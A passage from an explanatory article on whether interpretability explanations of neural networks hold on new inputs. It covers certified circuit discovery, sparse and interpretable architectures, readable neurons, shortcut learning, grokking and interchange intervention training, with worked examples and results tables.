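4. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is above $\tau$. A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs and the large number of components.
5. Abstain on all other components, which in practice leaves them out of the circuit.

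The guarantee covers any change of up to $r$ examples, where a change can be an addition, a deletion or a substitution, and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the ratio is 5.67, so $r = 5$.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples. In a share $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the runs, the random deletions remove all $r$ of them, and the search sees the same data as before the change. Only the remaining runs can give a different result, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

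$$\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 0.5,$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

The argument by Anani and colleagues supports the conclusion that up to $r$ changes can't turn a certified "in" into a certified "out" or the reverse, although the list of abstentions can change. A certified component keeps its majority, but its share could fall from 96% to 60%, and a new run of the procedure would then abstain on it. This guarantee is slightly weaker than their claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged, with 99.9% confidence in their experiments.

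The guarantee holds however unusual the replacement examples are, but only if there are at most $r$ of them. In the main image experiments, $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.6 and $r$ was 1, so the guarantee covered a change to one photograph in 50. It did not cover moving to a new dataset, which changes all 50.

For language tasks, the researchers reached $r = 59$ with 100 prompts by setting $p_{\text{del}}$ to 0.99. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how the procedure handles an empty dataset.

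### What the experiments measured

The theorem does not cover accuracy or faithfulness. Anani and colleagues tested accuracy separately, by finding circuits on ordinary data and running them alone on shifted data. They used ResNet-101, a convolutional network, for images and GPT-2 small for language. Circuit sizes are given as percentages of the components or connections the search could choose from.

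| Test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit (size) | Certified circuit (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as in discovery | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A: photos that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photos | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside the categories | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |
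| Names, with distracting text | 98% | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| Harder version of the name task | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
| Greater-than, with distracting text | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

The certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary circuits and at least as accurate in every row. Part of this improvement comes from averaging over many runs. On images, circuits that included every component with a simple majority of the votes also beat the ordinary circuits, but by less, so the stricter threshold helped too. The gains depend on the network and the search method. On a vision transformer, for example, peak accuracy differed by at most about 2 points.

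These accuracies are weak evidence that an explanation holds on new inputs. The full network is right on 7% of ImageNet-A, so a faithful circuit would also score about 7%. A circuit that scores 94% is not reproducing what the network does with those pictures. High accuracy is also easy to reach, because the researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The language tasks don't have this weakness, since the right answer varies from prompt to prompt, but on the harder name task the certified circuit still scored 12 points higher than the model. The table also shows each circuit at the size that did best on that test set, which a researcher could not choose in advance for unknown inputs.

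Anani and colleagues also tested stability more directly by repeating the search on the shifted images. The new certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O. The theorem does not cover this measured result, which suggests that voting finds parts the search would also choose on other data. To find out whether those parts explain the network on that data, researchers would have to compare the circuit's answers with the network's, including the network's mistakes.

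### Where stability and diversity conflict

Voting across runs can't reveal a path that is inactive on every example in the discovery data. In the toy network, every run would leave out the path carrying $r$, so the procedure would certify that path as unimportant.

It can also discard paths that diverse data were meant to bring in. Suppose 5 of 50 examples need a certain component, and the search includes it whenever at least one of the five is present. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, all five are deleted in 7.8% of runs. The component then gets 92% of the votes, below the 0.95 threshold, so the circuit omits it even though a tenth of the examples need it. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, which gives the stronger guarantee, it gets only 41%.

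Grouping similar examples before voting within each group would reduce this conflict. The abstentions are useful too. Anani and colleagues found that many of the neurons they left out of a circuit for digital watches respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches but aren't part of the watch. Others could belong to a mechanism that the model uses only for some inputs. Parekh recommends reporting the contingent connections alongside the core, which gives later researchers a list of parts to check first when the core fails on new data.

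## Architectures designed to be easier to interpret

A network can be built with some weights fixed at exactly zero. No signal passes through those weights on any input, so an explanation can safely ignore them. A sparsity penalty on explanations, by contrast, leaves paths out of the explanation that are still in the network.

A neuron in GPT-2 small reads from all 768 numbers in the residual stream and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 connections. If a researcher explains a behaviour with three of them, any of the other 1,533 could be inactive on the discovery dataset and active on other inputs. If the neuron had only ten connections, the researcher could examine the other seven one by one. A small network can still have paths that are inactive on a given dataset. For example, the toy network $y = u + 4r + (s - t)$ has only four paths, and the one from $r$ is inactive if $r$ is always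 0 in the dataset. However, the formula is short enough for a reader to see the $4r$ term and know that $r$ can affect the output.

This is the argument for the interpretable architectures that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list among their remedies. Researchers have good evidence that some designs produce smaller circuits or more readable parts. The evidence that explanations of such networks hold more often on new kinds of input is weaker and comes mostly from individual cases.

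### Prototype networks

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite two designs. One is the prototype network, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It recognises a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The network compares each region with stored prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird in the training set, and keeps the best match for each prototype. If $d$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\epsilon$ a small constant, the similarity is $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, which is large when $d$ is close to zero.
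3. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

The network's accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species was close to that of ordinary networks. People can also look at the matched parts to see why the network chose a species.

The comparison and the weighted sum are easy to follow, but the vectors come from an ordinary network, which is as hard to interpret as any other. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that two regions can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person. They misled the matching with deliberately altered images and with ordinary JPEG compression. Compression changes the input distribution only mildly, so the explanation could fail on new inputs even though the architecture guaranteed that it would take the form of a comparison and a weighted sum.

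### Softmax linear units

The second design aims to make a language model's neurons easier to interpret. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in June 2022, Elhage and colleagues discouraged this by changing the function that computes a neuron's output:

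$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax gives each neuron in the layer a share between 0 and 1, and the largest input gets the largest share. The vectors $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,2,2)$ have the same length, but the function turns them into about $(3.8,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. A concept spread evenly over four neurons therefore comes out about a quarter as strong as one represented by a single neuron.

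With the new activation function, the share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 35% to 60%. The function by itself made the model worse at predicting text, so Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size. But rescaling can also amplify small values, so a concept spread thinly over many neurons can still affect later layers. They found evidence that this happened, and warned that the design may make some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply. That would be a bad tradeoff for someone who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs, because explanations are likely to omit the hidden features.

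### Training with most weights at zero

Weight-sparse transformers limit the number of connections in the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models similar in architecture to GPT-2 on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps the largest ones in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts out dense, with nearly all its weights nonzero, and the number kept falls gradually over the first half of training. The limit on activations, the values the model computes as it runs, is milder, and about one in four can be nonzero.

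Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention, so it is much smaller than an attention head. An automatic search chooses which nodes to keep by minimising the task error plus a penalty for each node. The target was usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

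The search replaces every node outside the circuit with its average over the whole training distribution. Unlike Wang and colleagues' averages over similar sentences, this removes most of the information that the task prompts share, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply that information.

Gao and colleagues give a similar reason for not patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Because both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, patching made good scores easier to reach but gave less satisfying circuits.

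### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training data. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections at every level of task performance they tried.

They also found that the model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average, but performance collapsed when only the circuit's nodes were removed. A strong backup route, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, is therefore unlikely on the tested prompts.

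The search rewards a circuit for doing the task well, even if the circuit outperforms the full model. Both tests also use the same prompts that the search used to find the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, including those nine, which leaves 32 to check. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any task prompts. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets, whose six main channels have 283 connections.

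### How the explanations fare on ordinary code

Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes meant the same thing throughout the training data as they did on the task, but others didn't.

They also tested the quotation-mark circuit's simplifying assumption that the attention head's query is constant. Fixing the query at a constant value on all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The simplification therefore misses about 18% of the query's effect on ordinary code.

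Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. In the bracket-counting model, two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal, and Gao and colleagues left the later one out of their description. To justify this, they replaced its signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's, which raised the loss on the training data by 0.0007 per token. Removing the signal entirely raised it by 0.004. The layers therefore do almost the same job on this data, but the description could still fail on inputs where they differ.

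### Mistakes predicted from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit let the researchers predict how the model would fail on unusual inputs. The task is to close a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Certain channels detect each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model outputs "]]".

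An average is a poor way to count brackets. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.07. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.10 for a nested list with two opening brackets and 0.05 for a flat list with one, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model treats it as flat. And if a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average after 20 tokens is 0.10 and the model treats the list as nested.

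Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. Unmatched brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list with "]]", and long nested lists made it output "]". The second mistake also occurred in the unpruned model, where it varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also made this mistake.

This is better evidence of generalisation than high accuracy on new data, because the explanation predicted where the model would go wrong. But both predictions come from one circuit. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The dense models made mistakes that suggest they count brackets in a similar way. The experiment therefore shows that this mechanism was easy enough to find in a sparse model, but not whether explanations of sparse models predict better than explanations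 of dense ones.

### The cost of sparse weights

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference arises because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software could help, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or to match the most capable models.

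For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes.

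*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a follow-up by Drori (2026) that joined a sparse core to a dense output layer in a model trained on simple stories. Keeping only part of the model sparse recovered more of the lost performance than training a fully sparse model did.

### Bridges to dense models

Most people will keep using dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model to imitate one. At each layer, a pair of small maps called a bridge translates the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises inaccurate translations and requires the predictions to match the dense model's when the computation switches partway through from either model to the other.

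The researchers then changed one node in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. When they changed the node for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment targeted the model's prediction of a colon at the end of a line and had a weaker effect.

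These preliminary results come from four-layer models. They show that the node corresponds to something the dense model can use, but the dense model could have other mechanisms that the sparse one lacks. The translation between the two models might also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder, and when Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on harmful requests, the information the autoencoders lost mattered much more off-distribution.

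### Explaining single weights

A weight that belongs to a circuit for one task may serve other functions on other text. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested whether a single description could cover everything an individual MLP weight does across the training distribution, using two sparse models and two dense ones.

For each weight, they removed it and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python function. For example, a rule might pick out words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". To score a rule, the researchers kept the weight only at the positions where the rule applied and calculated

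$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the original loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies. If these are 3.000, 3.010 and 3.002, recovery is 0.8. Keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should give a recovery close to zero. A weight counts as interpretable if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions.

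The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score on ten further samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | Fresh text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
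| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Choosing the best of 100 rules can lead to overfitting, and this happened more with the dense models. More than half of the weights that had seemed interpretable in Pythia-70m no longer did on fresh text, compared with about a twentieth in the sparse code model. This is partly because single weights in a dense model usually have tiny effects, which are hard to measure. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

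All the text for each model came from one distribution, so the experiment doesn't test a distribution shift. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test.

### The case for reading ordinary networks

Some researchers now doubt that networks need a special architecture to be interpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

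That evidence included a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. On this view, a neuron gains new uses by extending an old one. For example, a language-model neuron that began by detecting "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

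Architecture still matters in this account. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes of the kind that engineers introduced to help deep networks learn. The training data and model size stayed the same. If this account is right, a network can be made easier to interpret without the drawbacks of sparse weights.

In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

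The last test goes beyond the discovery data, since the descriptions led to new inputs with the predicted effect. But it can't rule out that something else also activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes. The small rise in average loss has a similar weakness, because a 2.9% increase could be spread evenly across tokens or could come from the loss nearly quadrupling on 1% of otherwise typical tokens.

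### What a neuron writes and when it fires

A neuron in an MLP layer adds a vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. The vector is part of the weights, so it is the same on every input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap used this to revisit the objection that neurons respond to unrelated things. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire.

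One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes "John" more likely in both of these otherwise unrelated texts. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

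This partly addresses the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found, that BERT neurons seemed to change meaning between datasets. A description of what a neuron writes depends less on the dataset than a description of what makes it fire does. But to predict the model's behaviour on a new input, a researcher also has to know whether the neuron will fire on it and how later layers will use the neuron's output.

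### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The definition affects how many neurons count as having a single meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now puts the figure at about 70% in a random sample of 500, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the two figures in the often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

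Nanda's other objection, reported in Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the original reasons for studying mechanisms was to anticipate problems in situations outside the training data. Success on common text is weak evidence that a method can do this.

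In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used readable neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

The two approaches measure different things, so both results can be right. A neuron in a dense model may have a clear meaning even if few of its thousands of weights do. The dense models in the single-weight study were also far smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower, more recognisable neurons. But researchers can understand a model's components without knowing which paths between them matter, as the connections missing from the name circuit showed. Such connections are easier to find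 in a sparse model, which has fewer of them, than in a dense model, even one with perfectly readable neurons.

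## Training methods that shape the network's mechanisms

A researcher may explain a model by saying it applies a certain rule. If the model has learned a shortcut that gives the same answers as the rule on the training data, the explanation will fail on inputs where the rule and the shortcut give different answers. Whether the model learns the rule or the shortcut depends on the training data, the inductive bias of the training method and any regularisation.

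### Why the training loss leaves the mechanism open

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so it can't distinguish a rule from a shortcut that gives the same outputs, as with the stars and moons. Often, though, neither fits perfectly. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a simple case with two noisy signals, a stable one that is equally reliable in every setting and a shortcut whose reliability varies. The training data favour the shortcut exactly when it matches the label more often, on average, than the stable signal. Suppose the stable signal is right on 90% of examples, and the shortcut on 98% in one setting and 70% in another. If 80% of the data come from the first setting, the shortcut is right on 92.4% overall, so the data favour it. If half come from each, it is right on only 84%,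 so the data favour the stable signal.

Real training is less predictable. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small transformers had to learn to tell whether a sum was odd or even, but an easier cue, such as whether the first number was odd, often gave the right answer. On heavily imbalanced data, one-layer models were 90% to 100% accurate where the cue was right and at most 20% accurate where it was wrong, even after 15,000 passes through the data. But two-layer models learned the full rule more often as the imbalance grew, up to 77% of the time.

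### How a larger vocabulary favours the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small to continue a pattern. Each prompt shows three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a second triple in the same pattern. After "cat dog dog sun hat" the answer is "hat", and after "cat dog cat sun hat" it is "sun".

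To create a shortcut, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to a single role in training. For example, "dog" might always be a B. When every token has a fixed role, a model can ignore the pattern and learn only that if the third token is a B token, the answer is the last token of the prompt. At test time, they reversed the roles, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models did almost perfectly on familiar prompts whether or not tokens kept one role throughout training. But models trained with every token's role fixed failed when the roles were reversed. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every role had been fixed.

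Li and Webb also tested the mechanism directly. They averaged the internal state at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts, then added the difference to the state on a new prompt. If the model represents the pattern separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. With 100 tokens, the switch rate fell from 98% when no roles were fixed to almost zero when all roles were fixed.

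Vocabulary size affected the switch rate even when tokens had no fixed roles. When models first reached 95% accuracy, the switch rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. One possible explanation is description length, since listing which of two roles each token plays takes 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000, while the rule stays the same length.

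Architecture mattered less. A plain MLP without attention also reached a switch rate of 100% with a large vocabulary, but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. The models were small and trained on artificial tasks, and the transformers developed only some of the attention heads that large language models use for such patterns.

### When the shortcut is simpler than the rule

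In other tasks, the shortcut has the shorter description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising strings of some zeros followed by equally many ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with these strings may list the two, and will then reject 000111.

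The main experiment compares two ways of training a model to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, `add(square(double(2)), 1)` gives 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One model sees all the working so far in one long text, as in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The other, a recursive model, starts a fresh text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

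Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts that were visible in the full text but not in the separate texts. Every model was at least 90% accurate on new expressions from the training distribution. The table shows results for three of the six shortcuts after the researchers broke the link between each shortcut and the right answer.

| Planted shortcut | Recursive model's accuracy | Full-text model's accuracy | Full-text answers that follow the shortcut |
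|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a result from a deeply nested step | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Use a hidden intermediate number | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Use whether the answer's position is odd or even | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

Yang and colleagues prove that the full-text model could have represented the true rule with only modestly more parameters than the recursive model needs. They also prove that if a full-text rule fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem, it must depend on irrelevant context. Such a rule will get some subproblem from its own training data wrong when that subproblem appears alone. A researcher can test for this dependence by removing the context and checking whether the answer changes.

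Restricting the context works only if someone knows which parts of it are irrelevant, and it doesn't prevent shortcuts within a subproblem. The recursive model's accuracy also fell to 76.4% on the longest expressions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

The most familiar way to build a preference for simplicity into training is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its basic form, it adds a penalty to the loss:

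$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Weight decay is central to research on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them rises sharply. A common test is modular addition, such as adding hours on a clock. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that structured internal representations appear at the same time as this rise, and that in modular arithmetic they consist of waves of different frequencies. Two checkpoints of one network can therefore have the same training accuracy but different mechanisms, and an explanation of the earlier checkpoint may be wrong for the later one.

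*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports training ten networks at each of eight strengths of weight decay. No network generalised at 0.001 or 0.01. All ten did at each strength tested from 0.1 to 1.0, and the time they took to generalise fell to about a sixth over that range. At 2.0 only three generalised, and at 5.0 none did.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer an explanation. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting the training targets exactly, and the remaining error keeps changing its features after it already gets every training answer right. For a simple class of networks whose features are temporarily fixed, the share of each part of the target that the network leaves unfitted is

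$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ measures how easily the network can change its output in that direction, and $D$ is 2 for a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms. If $\lambda = 0.01$, the unfitted share is 2% where $\Lambda = 1$ but 50% where $\Lambda = 0.02$, so the largest errors remain where the current features are weakest. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting these errors strengthens the features. If so, the network gradually builds the features the task requires.

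The theory predicts that doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay roughly halves the delay, until the decay becomes too strong for the features to grow. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training small networks at 7,560 combinations of the two settings. But the timing alone doesn't show that the mechanism changed, because Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same relationship for linear models, which learn no new features. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether its mechanism changed.

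The delay doesn't always require weight decay either. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a delay without weight decay in a model with one feature that always reveals the right label and many that are unrelated to it. The useful feature has a small amplitude $\varepsilon$, so the model learns it slowly, and meanwhile fits the training data using chance patterns in the other features. Li and Webb saw something similar in models trained without weight decay. With 50 tokens, their standard model first used token statistics, and developed the pattern mechanism only after about 6.5 times as much training as it needed to reach 95% accuracy. A far smaller model learned the mechanism and the task together.

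In Gning and Dohmatob's model, weight decay can also remove the useful feature. When training ends, its contribution to the output is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right),$$

where $q$ is the share of the variation in the training labels that the irrelevant features can't fit by chance. Let $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. The contribution is 0.9 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but 0 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The feature predicts the label perfectly in both cases. At the smaller amplitude, however, the model needs larger weights to use it, and the penalty makes those too expensive.

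A bias towards simplicity helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, but harms when a shortcut is simpler. What counts as simple depends on the penalty, since a rule that is short to state may need large weights.

### Training a network to match a causal model

Researchers who know which mechanism they want can train for it directly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite one way to do this, interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The method turns patching from a test into a training objective:

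1. Write down a causal model, which is a small program whose variables stand for the steps of the desired computation.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons.
3. Choose two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the causal model on $b$, but give one variable $V$ the value it has on $s$.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network by running it on $b$ with the matched part set to its value on $s$.
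5. Penalise any difference between the two outputs, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

If $\mathcal{C}_V(b,s)$ and $\mathcal{N}_V(b,s)$ are the outputs of the causal model and the network after the swap, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal{C}_V(b,s),\, \mathcal{N}_V(b,s)\big).$$

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the combined objective as

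$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}.$$

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1. Its two neurons and its output are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1,$$

and a positive $y$ means "true". The network answers correctly on all four inputs. In the causal model, $V_1$ is the first input, $V_2$ is the second, and the output is $V_1$ AND $V_2$. The researchers match $V_1$ to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$.

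If the base is $(0,1)$ and the source is $(1,0)$, swapping $V_1$ gives the causal model two ones, so it outputs "true". The network has $h_1 = 0.45$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.5$ from the base, so $y = -0.05$, which means "false". The standard logistic loss for this mismatch is 0.72. The task loss on the base is 0.49, so with $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is 1.21.

One step of Geiger and colleagues' training on this swap raises the 0.45 weight to 0.5012 and changes other weights by similarly small amounts. The swap then gives $y = 0.13$, or "true". The penalty falls to 0.63 while the task loss rises to 0.54, for a total of 1.17. The network still answers all four inputs correctly. It disagreed with the causal model on 6 of the 32 possible swaps before the step and on none after it.

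### What the training achieved

In Geiger and colleagues' first experiment, each image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left one indicates which of the other three the network should report. The training images never have certain digits in certain positions, such as a 2 at the top right, but the test images do. The causal model reads each digit and then selects one. The "swaps" columns show how often the network and the causal model agreed after a swap.

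| Training method | Right answers, training | Right answers, test | Swaps, training | Swaps, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by moving digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, swaps within one position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, swaps between positions too | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

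The third method made the network match the causal model on nearly every training swap, but the match almost disappeared on the test images. The fourth succeeded because it also moved internal values between positions. This let the network process the internal representation of a 2 at the top right, although no training image had a 2 there. The success depended on the researchers' knowledge that a digit means the same thing in every position.

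On a second task, following commands in a grid world, interchange training raised accuracy on new combinations involving size from 41.7% to 65.7%, but accuracy on new directions only from 0% to 0.3%. In a third experiment, on logical relations between sentences, extra training examples led to almost perfect answers but poor agreement under swaps. Interchange training achieved nearly 100% on both measures when the researchers matched the causal variable to a middle or later layer.

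### What zero loss guarantees

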